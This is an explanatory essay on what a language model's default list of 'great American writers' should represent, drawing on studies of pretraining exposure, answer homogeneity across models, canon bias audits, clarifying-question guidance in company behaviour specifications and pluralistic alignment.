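# What a representative default answer from a language model should mean

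## What an open list question is, and what models answer

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Its developers then train it further to answer requests, many of which ask for a list. A list question is closed if facts fully determine the answer, as with a request for the first ten presidents of the United States. An open list question asks for people or works and has many defensible answers. For example, two well-read people asked to "name ten great American writers" could give lists that share only three names without either being wrong.

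Open questions make up a large part of what people ask. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered 37,426 short English requests that people had typed to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and ended up with 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended ones. The three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because a model did the sorting and the open group includes slogans and stories as well as lists.

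The request about American writers doesn't specify, for example, whether poets count or whether "great" means admired or influential. The default answer is the one a model gives when the user states no further preference. It has to draw on the record, meaning the surviving works, criticism, teaching lists and online text from which a model learns who matters.

The record leaves out people who never had the schooling or a publisher, and others whose work was published but went out of print. Universities, critics and publishers then select from what survives, and the canon is the set of works and authors they treat as most worth preserving and studying. An anthology, a book of selected works by many authors, is one place where named editors make that choice in public. In *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025) quote the critic Richard Ohmann's definition of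 a canon as a "shared understanding of what literature is worth preserving". They also cite the critic John Guillory's objection that a fixed canon favours an elite and shuts out groups without power.

Skew is the difference between a group's share in the record, or in a model's answers, and its share in a stated reference. In Toro Isaza and Kopp's audit, 77% of the American authors whom models named were White, against 58% of the American population, a skew of 19 percentage points. Calling a difference a skew does not imply that it is wrong, since its size and even its direction depend on the reference, and Toro Isaza and Kopp list four possible references.

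### How a model arrives at ten names

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software either takes the most probable one or picks one at random, weighted by probability. After "1.", the probable tokens are the beginnings of writers' names. Once "Mark Twain" is on the first line, Twain becomes improbable for the second, while names that often appear beside his in other lists become more probable. Many current models can draft and revise a list in a separate reasoning step before they answer, but without that step, no part of the procedure evaluates the ten names as a set.

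The probabilities come first from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from books, websites and other sources. A name that appears often in passages about American writing gets a high probability in that context. This link is hard to measure because most developers keep their training text secret, but the text behind the OLMo models is public. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in all 7.4 trillion tokens of it. Two OLMo models then judged, pair by pair, which entity was more popular. For people, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the counts, where 1 would mean the same order throughout.

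That figure overstates the link, because Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent entities of each type, and two such different groups are easy to tell apart. Among the 200 frequent people the correlation was 0.60, and among the 200 rare ones it was 0.14. A list of great writers draws on the frequent group, where counts explain a fair amount but leave much unexplained. A model can also rely on how often a name appears instead of on knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that a few countries take up most of the country mentions in training text, and that large countries tend to get more mentions (a correlation of 0.62). A model that always picked the more familiar name as the larger country would therefore often be right.

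Critical praise explains some of what the counts don't. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, assembled 200 films: 80 that critics rank highly but that earned little, 80 box-office hits that critics ignore, and 40 with both kinds of success. They showed eight models two films at a time and asked which one the model preferred, 20,000 times per model. All eight models preferred the critics' films to the hits, choosing them in 65.6% of direct contests for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 87.8% for GPT-5.4. The hits were more widely discussed, judging by IMDb, where the median hit had 312,582 user votes and the median critics' film had 26,432. Within each developer's pair of models, the larger one favoured the critics' films more strongly.

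When Jee and Shaw asked four of the models which film they would recommend to a general audience, the rankings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the preference rankings, while rankings from rewordings of the preference question correlated with one another at about 0.85. This result comes from forced choices between two films rather than lists of writers, but it still bears on the word "great". A request for great writers reads more like a question of merit than a request for something most people would enjoy, so it probably pulls the answer towards canonical names with prestige in reviews and syllabuses.

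After pretraining, developers train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on judgments of which of two answers is better (preference training). This later training makes the answers more useful, but it usually makes them less varied too. One cause is that the people judging the answers tend to prefer more typical text, meaning text to which a model fresh from pretraining gives a higher probability. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in raters' judgments of helpfulness across 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness.

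A short formula shows how a mild taste for the familiar becomes a strong one. Suppose the reward for an answer y is its true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α · log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the answer after pretraining, and α is the weight of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Preference training raises the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model near its starting point. For answers of equal quality, the optimal new probability is proportional to p(y) raised to the power γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Since α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the ratio between any two unequal probabilities grows. If two writers would serve equally well on the list, but one is twice as probable as the other after pretraining, that writer becomes four times as probable with γ = 2 and eight times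 with γ = 3.

Requests for a single item show the effect most plainly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on questions where every option should be equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The post *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* found that when Gemma-3, a Google model, names cities, four cities make up 75% of its answers. A list of ten, however, can't repeat one name ten times. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for several items produces a wider spread of answers than asking for one, and that also asking for the items' probabilities widens the spread further. Asked directly for US states, models kept returning California and Texas. When the request also asked for probabilities, those Claude 4 Sonnet gave were close to the frequencies of the fifty names in a large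 training corpus. So when users ask for ten American writers, any narrowing shows up more as similar lists across users than as repetition within a list.

Supervised fine-tuning also reduces the variety of a model's answers, sometimes more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the answers of Olmo 3, from the same OLMo family, were after each stage of training, over 15 tasks. In the version trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety and preference training another 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, the losses were 38% and 23%. The two versions ended with 38% and 34% of the original variety. Karouzos and colleagues trace the difference to the example answers used in fine-tuning, which for the reasoning version came from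 two other models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that, with suitable data, supervised fine-tuning can widen answers that are too narrow or narrow answers that are too scattered.

Losing some variety is an improvement, because a pretrained model gives many kinds of wrong answers and training removes them. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers, using tasks whose answers can be checked. When they looked only at correct answers, 83% of the decline in variety remained on one test of following instructions, but just 38% remained on a programming test. The two effects are harder to separate for an open list question, which has no answer key. A measure of variety falls in the same way whether the model stops naming a novelist who never existed, which improves the list, or a real one whom many critics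 admire, which narrows it.

### The same answer from many models

Jiang and colleagues tested how much switching to another company's model would help a user who finds one model's list too predictable. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In the best-known example, 25 models were asked to "Write a metaphor about time", and their answers clustered around the idea that time is a river, with a smaller group describing time as a weaver.

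In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed how much this proves. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero for any competent writer, human or machine. Schaeffer and colleagues used a harder comparison, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than the first comparison suggested.

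When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% still used a river, and 13.6% included a weaver. They dispute what such a percentage means when nobody has collected human answers under the same conditions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that do the same may have collapsed onto one idea, or may accurately reflect human habit.

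The same doubt applies to lists of writers. If ten models all name Twain, a hundred American English teachers might too. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they have distorted the record, but good evidence that someone who asks several models will see few new names.

This is also why a default answer matters more than one critic's list. Suppose 30% of critics would put a certain novelist among their ten great American writers. If a thousand readers each consult a different critic, about 300 of them will find the novelist. If they all ask a model that returns its ten most probable names, either all of them will or none will. Random variation between answers makes the result less extreme, but later training has removed much of that variation, and other models tend to favor the same names. Harold Bloom, the Yale critic who published *The Western Canon* in 1994, signed his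 choices and argued over them in print with feminist and postcolonial critics, whereas a default answer reaches each reader privately, with no rival list beside it.

Schaeffer and colleagues worry that if billions of people use models for creative work and the models converge, the range of human expression could shrink. Models' answers also end up on the web, and then in the text used to train later models. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated training on generated text made rare items gradually disappear. It is an open question whether models' lists of writers are already contributing to this effect.

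### An audit of book lists

In early work on models and literature, Kent Chang and colleagues tested in 2023 which books GPT-4 had memorised. According to a summary by Toro Isaza, of IBM Research, and Kopp, a consultant, the model was best at recalling science fiction, fantasy and works out of copyright in the United States. It was worst at recalling works by Black authors and English-language fiction from outside the US and Britain. But a model can recommend a novel it hasn't memorised, because the title also appears in reviews, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. Toro Isaza and Kopp therefore asked models for titles directly.

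They used four models: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and two from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the much smaller Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The requests came in five basic wordings:

- "Name [n] [descriptive] books"
- "Recommend [n] [descriptive] books"
- "Can you recommend [n] [descriptive] books?"
- "What [descriptive] books should I read?"
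- "What are the [n] best [descriptive] books?"

Three variants of the first wording limited the list to books published before 2000, between 2000 and 2015, or after 2015. The number n was 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Toro Isaza and Kopp filled the description slot with "fiction", "classic", "literary canon", "Western literary canon" or "global literary canon", or left it empty. They set the software to take the most probable token at every step, so the results show each model's most likely answer without random variation.

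The four models returned 30,302 pairs of author and title, with 2,238 different titles among them. These ten came up most often:

| Author | Title | Times named |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | *Pride and Prejudice* | 652 |
| F. Scott Fitzgerald | *The Great Gatsby* | 489 |
| Harper Lee | *To Kill a Mockingbird* | 443 |
| George Orwell | *1984* | 418 |
| Miguel de Cervantes | *Don Quixote* | 391 |
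| Charlotte Brontë | *Jane Eyre* | 371 |
| Homer | *The Odyssey* | 357 |
| Emily Brontë | *Wuthering Heights* | 353 |
| Gabriel García Márquez | *One Hundred Years of Solitude* | 336 |
| J.D. Salinger | *The Catcher in the Rye* | 322 |

*Pride and Prejudice* was the most common title in all four models. The ten most common titles make up less than half a percent of all titles named but account for almost 14% of mentions. Half of all titles were named no more than twice, but the average was 13.5 times because a small group was named so often. The models agree on the most common answers but differ on the less common ones. No model named more than 745 different authors, but the four together named about 1,350.

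When the request was just for "fiction", or gave no description, the answers included some popular books such as *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. Half of the ten most frequent titles were still firmly in the Western canon.

Women made up 41% of the authors. Of the descriptions used in the requests, "fiction" produced the highest share of women, at 45%. Across models, the share ranged from 33% for the small Llama to 41% for the large Llama. These percentages count each author once, however often the name came up. The average male author came up 1.6 times as often as the average female author, so women received only about 30% of all mentions. A user who asks for ten names sees the most frequently named authors, so the share of mentions is probably the better guide for the request about American writers.

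By race, 78% of the authors in the collected data were White, 8% Asian, 8% Black and 3% Latino. Toro Isaza and Kopp again found differences in how often each name came up, with White authors named 1.5 times as often as Black authors, 1.9 times as often as Asian authors and 2.5 times as often as Native American authors. The few Latino authors came up slightly more often than White ones, perhaps because García Márquez was in the top ten. The two researchers assigned the labels themselves. On a sample of 100 authors, they agreed fully about gender, well about race and less well about nationality. They counted an author as White if the author looked White and had stated no other identity, a rule they themselves call problematic.

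Nationality produced the starkest result. Americans made up 52% of the authors and British writers 20%, and no other country reached 5%. Changing the description to "global literary canon" made little difference, as the United States and the United Kingdom still supplied more than 60% of the authors, and the only non-Western countries above 1% were Japan, India, China, Nigeria and Iran. The models treated "literary canon" and "Western literary canon" as nearly the same thing. Authors with at least one nationality from outside the US, Canada, Europe and Australia were 14% of the total for "literary canon", 12% for "Western literary canon" and 20% for "global literary canon".

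Toro Isaza and Kopp also asked the models for each author's gender, race and nationality, and the answers show that a lack of information about the authors does not explain the pattern. The three larger models gave the right gender at least 97% of the time and correctly identified 97% to 99% of the Black authors as Black. For White authors, the same models often gave a nationality and left out race. GPT-4o described only 34% of the White authors as White.

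For comparison, Toro Isaza and Kopp took two famous lists by conservative defenders of the canon. Bloom's has 26 names. The other is from *To Reclaim a Legacy*, a 1984 report on university teaching by William Bennett, then chairman of the US National Endowment for the Humanities. It has 38 entries, including the Bible and the US Constitution. Bloom's list includes four women (Austen, Emily Dickinson, George Eliot and Virginia Woolf), or about 15%, and Bennett's includes two (Austen and Eliot), or about 5%. These percentages are swapped in the paper's running text. The American novelists on Bennett's list are Hawthorne, Melville, Twain and Faulkner, all White men.

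The models named a far larger share of women than either critic did. A list of over a thousand authors will almost inevitably be more mixed than a list of 26, but the gap also holds among the models' ten most frequent titles, four of which are by women. Toro Isaza and Kopp conclude that the models resemble Bloom and Bennett on race and nationality, but their numbers only partly support this. By their count, each critic's list is 96% or 97% White, roughly twenty percentage points higher than the full set of authors the models named. The resemblance is strongest among the most frequent titles, where García Márquez is the only author from outside Europe and the United States.

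The audit has limits that matter for the request about American writers. Toro Isaza and Kopp asked for books, which gave poets and essayists less chance to appear, and they did not limit their requests to American writers. All the requests were in English, and all four models came from American companies. The audit also left out system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to their consumer products, which may change what a user sees.

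### Newer models

The four models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit on current ones. Most of the evidence from related subjects points the same way. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) tested how Google's Gemma 3 recommended films to users about whom it had almost no information. When the request gave no details about the user, 91.3% of the films were Western, the same share as for a user described as German. For a user described as Japanese, 22% were Western. The default user was in effect a Westerner, though the model could adjust its recommendations when given details about the user.

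Answers about places show a similar lean. *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes research in which ChatGPT repeatedly ranked richer, well-documented regions favourably. The researchers attribute this to centuries of uneven information production and consider it a structural problem that no simple correction will remove.

Toro Isaza and Kopp's audit was restricted to English, but the language of a question can change which names a model gives. *Same question, different history* (2026) tested models in several languages on disputes over who deserves credit for an achievement. Lesser-known claimants appeared markedly more often when the question was in their own language, while Wright, Bell and Newton appeared in 98% to 100% of answers in every language. If literature follows the same pattern, a request in Spanish or Japanese would add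 local names to the list and keep the most famous American ones.

Since 2024, assistants have begun searching the web, so their lists can depend on current pages as well as on training. Reedsy, a company that sells services to authors, reports that ChatGPT checks whether a book exists and fits the request before recommending it, and may drop a book whose details are hard to confirm. This claim comes from a marketing newsletter written without access to ChatGPT's internals. If it is right, searching reduces the number of invented books in lists but also gives well-documented books a further advantage.

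Models have also changed in how far they can go beyond their first answer. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for people in a given profession over 100 rounds, each time ruling out everyone already named. Overall, the models produced a new name in 78% of rounds and stalled in the rest, mostly by repeating someone. Google's Gemini 3 stalled in 5% of rounds and Alibaba's Qwen 3 in 42%. Weak models made many errors in the later rounds, and 71% of the names from the older Qwen 2.5 were not of people in the profession. A short default list from one of the best models leaves out many people whom the model would name correctly if the user asked again.

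## Working out what the person wants

"Name ten great American writers" has at least five readings. If the model picks the wrong one, the user may never find out, because ten famous writers look like a reasonable answer to almost any version of the question. This makes a misreading harder to correct than a list that is too short, since a user who wants more names can ask for them. The lists below show one way of answering each reading.

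| What the person may want | What decides a place | Ten names that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The most famous | How many people know the name | Mark Twain, Ernest Hemingway, Edgar Allan Poe, F. Scott Fitzgerald, John Steinbeck, Harper Lee, Stephen King, Dr. Seuss, Maya Angelou, Emily Dickinson |
| The best | The judgment of critics and scholars | Nathaniel Hawthorne, Herman Melville, Walt Whitman, Emily Dickinson, Mark Twain, Henry James, William Faulkner, Wallace Stevens, Ralph Ellison, Toni Morrison |
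| The most influential | Effect on later writers or on public life | Ralph Waldo Emerson, Henry David Thoreau, Edgar Allan Poe, Harriet Beecher Stowe, Walt Whitman, Mark Twain, Upton Sinclair, Ernest Hemingway, William Faulkner, Richard Wright |
| A spread for a syllabus | Coverage of periods, forms and traditions | Anne Bradstreet, Frederick Douglass, Herman Melville, Emily Dickinson, Mark Twain, Zora Neale Hurston, Tennessee Williams, Leslie Marmon Silko, Maxine Hong Kingston, Sandra Cisneros |
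| Something new to read | Merit, leaving out names the person already knows | Charles Chesnutt, Nella Larsen, Dawn Powell, John Williams, Charles Portis, Paule Marshall, James Welch, Lucia Berlin, Edward P. Jones, Percival Everett |

Another editor would fill the rows differently, but would still get five different lists. The lists here have fifty places in total, filled by forty writers. Twain is on four of them, but only he and Dickinson are among both the ten most famous and the ten best. Far more people have heard of Stephen King than of Wallace Stevens, but most critics would rank Stevens higher. Few critics admire Upton Sinclair's prose, but he is on the influential list because *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants, helped to bring about federal food laws.

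The word "great" can refer to fame, merit or influence. But the person hasn't said why they are asking, so however well a model parses the request, it can't tell from the words alone whether they are a teacher planning a syllabus or a reader who finished Hemingway years ago and wants something new.

### Changing the adjective and the language

Even when a user picks a more exact word than "great", the answer may hardly change. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions of the form "Who is the greatest writer?" They varied the description (greatest, most famous, most influential, most important or most impactful) and used fifteen professions, from poet and physicist to simply "person". They asked each question five times in each of ten languages (English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, French, Bengali, Portuguese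 and Urdu), which gave 11,250 answers. GPT-4o translated the questions and answers, and a program extracted the names of the people mentioned.

"Greatest" produced 6.2 names per answer and 1,098 different people, while "most famous" produced 5.2 names per answer and 886 people. Goethals and Rhue suggest that people agree more about what makes someone famous than about what makes someone great. Otherwise, they found only slight differences between the descriptions. Similarly, Toro Isaza and Kopp found that adding "global" to "literary canon" barely changed the books named.

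This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Goethals and Rhue compared how many names each description produced and how rare those names were, but did not check whether a given person suited "influential" better than "famous". Shakespeare, who appeared in 87.9% of the answers about writers, is a fair choice under all five descriptions. Asking about American writers would be a harder test, because the famous ones and the admired ones are less often the same people.

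The models treated a request for one person as an open question and gave 5.8 names on average. Claude gave the most names, with an average of 8.6, but its choices varied least when the description or the language changed.

Shakespeare came first in every language. The next most common writers were Tolstoy (55.6% of answers), Homer (43.2%), Cervantes (37.1%) and Dante (36.7%), followed by Dickens, Dostoevsky, Goethe, García Márquez and Victor Hugo. None of these ten writers is a woman or from the United States. In each of the fifteen professions, at least one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers, and Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of those about computer scientists. Goethals and Rhue also calculated a Gini coefficient for each profession, which is 0 when every name comes up equally often and approaches 1 when one name gets nearly all the mentions. It was above 0.70 for all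 fifteen.

Language affected lower-ranked names more than the top ones, and the arts more than the sciences. The models named 365 different writers and 384 poets, but only 97 physicists and 85 economists. For political figures, even the top name changed. Gandhi led in most languages, but Mao Zedong led in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela led in Urdu and Bengali. Languages with similar vocabularies tended to produce similar answers, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.53 depending on the model. *Same question, different history* found much the same pattern in disputes over who deserves credit.

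The answers also varied in length, averaging 7.9 names for questions in English and 4.1 for questions in Arabic, so Arabic speakers saw fewer alternatives. Part of that difference may come from the name-finding program, since such programs recognise Western names more reliably than Arabic ones. A larger problem is the lack of human answers for comparison, which Goethals and Rhue hope to collect through surveys. Without them, nobody can tell whether Bengali speakers who ask for the greatest writer would name Shakespeare themselves.

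### Which cues to use

The best cue is a stated purpose. "I teach eleventh grade and need ten great American writers for the spring" calls for the syllabus list, and "ten great American writers I probably haven't read" calls for less familiar names. Earlier conversation also helps, since someone who has spent half an hour discussing Faulkner's narrators doesn't need an introduction to Faulkner. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists this kind of context, background knowledge and the user's history among the things a model should consider. In one of its examples, a user asks for the roster of "the giants", and a model whose memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco baseball team can assume the user means that team.

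The language of the request is weaker evidence of what the person wants. Someone who asks in Spanish for great American writers may be interested in Latino authors, or may be a student in Madrid with an exam on Hemingway. The language justifies giving titles in Spanish translation, but it is weak grounds for choosing different authors. Location is also weak evidence. If a student mentions school, location can settle which country's curriculum they mean, but it reveals little about anyone's taste in books.

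Guessing taste from apparent identity is riskier. Suppose a user's account name is Maria Hernandez, and the model responds with a list of mostly Latina writers. Even if people with such names were twice as likely to be interested in those writers, say 20% instead of 10%, the guess would be wrong for four in five of them. The user would also have no sign that the model had guessed. Two students in the same class could come away with different ideas of who matters in American literature because of their surnames.

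Models do respond strongly to such details. Gemma 3, for example, recommended mostly non-Western films to a user described as Japanese. OpenAI warns against related mistakes. In one of its examples, a model grades the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem for a student called Mike and a student called Maria, and should give both the same score. In another, a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse", and the model should not assume that the nurse is a woman. These examples aren't about taste, but both mistakes treat a fact about a group as knowledge of a person. But when users bring up their identity themselves, as in "I'm Navajo and I'd like to read writers from my own nation", they are stating a preference, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

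### Answering, asking or labelling

Often a model has no useful cue. It can then answer at once, ask a question first, or give an answer with a label.

When a model answers immediately, the user has extra work only if it misread the request, in which case they have to read the names, notice the problem and write again. Asking a clarifying question first makes every user wait and reply, including those who would have been happy with the obvious list. Many people also haven't decided whether they want famous, critically admired or influential names, and they could decide more easily with some names in front of them.

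A simple comparison shows when a question is worth the trouble. Let p be the probability that the model's first reading is right, w the cost to the user of a wrong list, and q the cost of dealing with a question. Answering at once has an average cost of (1 − p)w, so asking is better only if

q < (1 − p)w

Suppose the first reading is right 60% of the time, a wrong list wastes 30 seconds, and a question takes 15 seconds to read and answer. Answering at once then wastes 12 seconds on average, which is less than the 15 seconds a question takes. Asking is better when mistakes are serious. OpenAI gives the example of a text message meant for a spouse that goes to a former partner, where almost any number of questions would be worthwhile.

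The calculation assumes that the user notices a wrong list. Someone who asked about the San Francisco Giants and got a football roster would notice immediately, but a student who wanted influential writers and got famous ones might copy all ten into an essay without noticing. The harm from such unnoticed mistakes raises w, but it is also the harm that a label reduces most. A labelled answer gives the ten names and a selection basis, meaning a statement of how the model chose them, and mentions another reading or two the user could request. Everyone then has an extra sentence to read, and those who wanted something else have to send a short follow-up.

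OpenAI recommends different responses to different kinds of ambiguity. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should ask about tone and memories, because only the user has that information and a generic card would be little use. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to look at a different Rochester. "Who's on the roster of the giants?" could refer to either of two American teams or a Japanese one, so the model should ask or cover the possibilities, and OpenAI counts an unsupported guess as a violation. If a developer wants code translated and only code in return, the model should not ask where the code will run. The approved answer states its assumption in a code comment.

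The writers request falls between the Rochester and Giants requests. No reading of it is as dominant as Rochester, New York, so there is more reason to ask a question. But the three Giants teams have no players in common, so a roster for the wrong team is worthless. A wrong list of writers still names ten real writers, some of whom probably belong on the right list, and the person can correct it in a few words. OpenAI's general rule is to attempt the task and mention what information would improve the answer, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear to attempt. Under that rule, a labelled list is the best default.

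Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leaves more to the model's judgment. It introduced *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should look for the "most plausible interpretation" of a request and read it neither too literally nor too liberally. They want Claude to ask for clarification when there is "genuine ambiguity", without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

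An example in the same document suggests that Claude can answer the request for writers without asking a question first, although a strict reading of "genuine ambiguity" would require one. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so a single word could be too literal an answer. The model deals with that uncertainty in its answer. Askell and Carlsmith also list unnecessary clarifying questions among the habits that make Claude annoying, at least in simple tasks that it carries out on a user's behalf. A list of writers is easier to correct than most such tasks, so there is even less reason to ask first.

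They also separate a person's immediate desire from the final goal behind it and from background standards that the person might never mention. When someone asks for ten American writers, the immediate desire is ten names. The final goal might be an essay, a quiz or a holiday book. The background standards probably include having exactly ten entries, all of them real people and American. A model can meet those standards without knowing the goal, which is one reason an immediate answer is rarely useless.

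### Company defaults and balance

OpenAI says it writes defaults down because working out the right behaviour from general principles each time, though possible in theory, is impractical during a conversation and would make a model's answers less predictable. Hints in the context can override some defaults, while others require an explicit instruction. The guidance on clarifying questions is in the first group, so a user who has already complained about being questioned doesn't need to complain again.

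OpenAI tells its models to assume that users who have given no hints have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. That works well for directions or a recipe. When someone asks for American books, it favours familiar authors, who suit newcomers but are of little use to someone who has read a lot of American literature. Average taste is also hard to define when the people asking include teachers, tourists and novelists.

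OpenAI's default, which can only be changed explicitly, is that on topics with several perspectives a model should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI also forbids models to steer users towards an agenda through selective emphasis or omission. Both rules are about debates and are awkward to apply to a list of ten writers. An essay can give a minority view a paragraph, but a writer is either on the list or not. Any ten names omit nearly everyone, so omission alone can't count as steering. Omitting writers for a hidden reason could, which is a further argument for a label.

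Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to keep its personal opinions on contested political topics, such as abortion, to itself by default. Choosing writers is normally a matter of taste, and a model that declined to choose would be no help. But the choice becomes political when people argue about which groups a list should include. Under the same default, the model would then explain the arguments without saying which side is right. It would still have to name ten writers, so it can't be fully neutral.

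These documents record what the companies intend, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always comply. OpenAI's guidance here is from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. They mention no change to the guidance on clarifying questions, but both updates included unspecified minor edits.

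### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers have a more general vocabulary for requests on which reasonable people differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a request x, the model's output M(x) should equal W(x). A single response can achieve this by combining the whole set.
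- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a particular perspective or property when someone specifies it.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

Complete Overton pluralism is impossible for a list question. If a hundred American writers have a reasonable claim to a place, there are about 17 trillion different lists of ten. An answer can instead cover the different readings of the request. Two names for each of the five readings would do this, but would give someone looking for unfamiliar writers only about two useful suggestions. One coherent list with a mention of the alternatives covers the same readings and is more useful.

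Distributional pluralism is more appealing across many users than for any one of them. A novelist whom 30% of critics would choose would appear in about 30% of a distributional model's answers, instead of in all or none. But each user sees only one answer. A student who received an unusual list couldn't tell it was unusual, and would get a different one by asking again. Current training also works against the method by narrowing the spread of answers. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) classes distributional pluralism as a descriptive approach, which matches what a population believes. Someone must therefore first decide whether that population is critics, teachers, readers or the public.

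Steerable pluralism fits a list question best because the request leaves out the user's purpose, which the user can supply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering, in which a model follows the values of a particular user. The source of the steering matters. A model can reasonably leave out *Moby-Dick* because it remembers the user saying they dislike long novels, but not because of the user's surname. Steering also can't produce the first answer for a stranger, so it depends on a default that is easy to change.

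Later work has shown that steering can be superficial. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the idea to organisations that want a model to follow their own decision policies. In one area of work, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process reached similarly accurate decisions, so checking only the decisions would have hidden the difference. Similarly, a model asked for influential writers could return its usual famous ten and describe each as influential, and most of the names would pass. Asking which later writers each one influenced would be a better check. *Whose Alignment?* also notes that training on the combined preferences of many people may build in a single consensus, which would make it harder to move the model away from the usual ten.

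Other researchers have tried to build Overton pluralism into models directly. Modular Pluralism, a method that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a main model with several others adapted to particular communities, and uses a further model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce the range of views by itself. Both methods suit questions of opinion better than lists, because a summary can keep five views in five sentences, while merging five lists into one of ten names discards most of their entries. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports an argument that ordinary training is already compatible with Overton pluralism, since longer answers typically include a few different perspectives. For example, models gave six names when Goethals and Rhue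 asked for one. But when a user asks for exactly ten writers, the length of the list is fixed, so the model can mention other views only in the sentence or two around it.

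## Choosing what the list should represent

People who dislike a list of great writers often call it unrepresentative, which can mean several things. A list of ten writers that includes five women roughly matches the share of women in the American population, but not their share of the authors in a nineteenth-century library. Someone therefore has to decide what the list should represent, and in what sense, before anyone can measure its skew.

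### Meanings of "representative"

The American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on the word "representative" in 1979 and 1980. According to *The William Kruskal Legacy* (Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur, 2007), the papers trace how probability sampling grew out of a loose notion of "representativeness". In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) list the six uses of the word that Kruskal and Mosteller found. One is praise for some data, with no reason given. Another is a promise to describe the sampling method later. A sample can also be representative because no selective force affected it, as in a fair lottery, but a list of great writers is selective on purpose. The remaining candidates are the miniature, the typical case and coverage.

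A miniature has the same proportions as the population it comes from. If 22% of a country's authors are women, so are 22% of the authors in the miniature. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed surveys of roughly this kind to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) quote his comparison with two barrels, one small and one very large. He reasoned that if samples from every part of both barrels match, a statistician can learn about the large barrel by examining the small one. Chasalow and Levy point out that a miniature can't match its population on every variable at once.

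Ten names can't cover every combination of even a few attributes, since two genders, five racial groups and three periods make 30 combinations. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a similar problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers who tried to balance the people in it could do so for only one attribute at a time, because there were too few pictures of each combination of race and gender. It is also unclear which group each name would represent. Toni Morrison could represent women, Black Americans, Midwesterners, novelists or Nobel laureates. Chasalow and Levy cite Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", in which a group tries to assemble delegates for all of humanity and can't settle what any one delegate represents.

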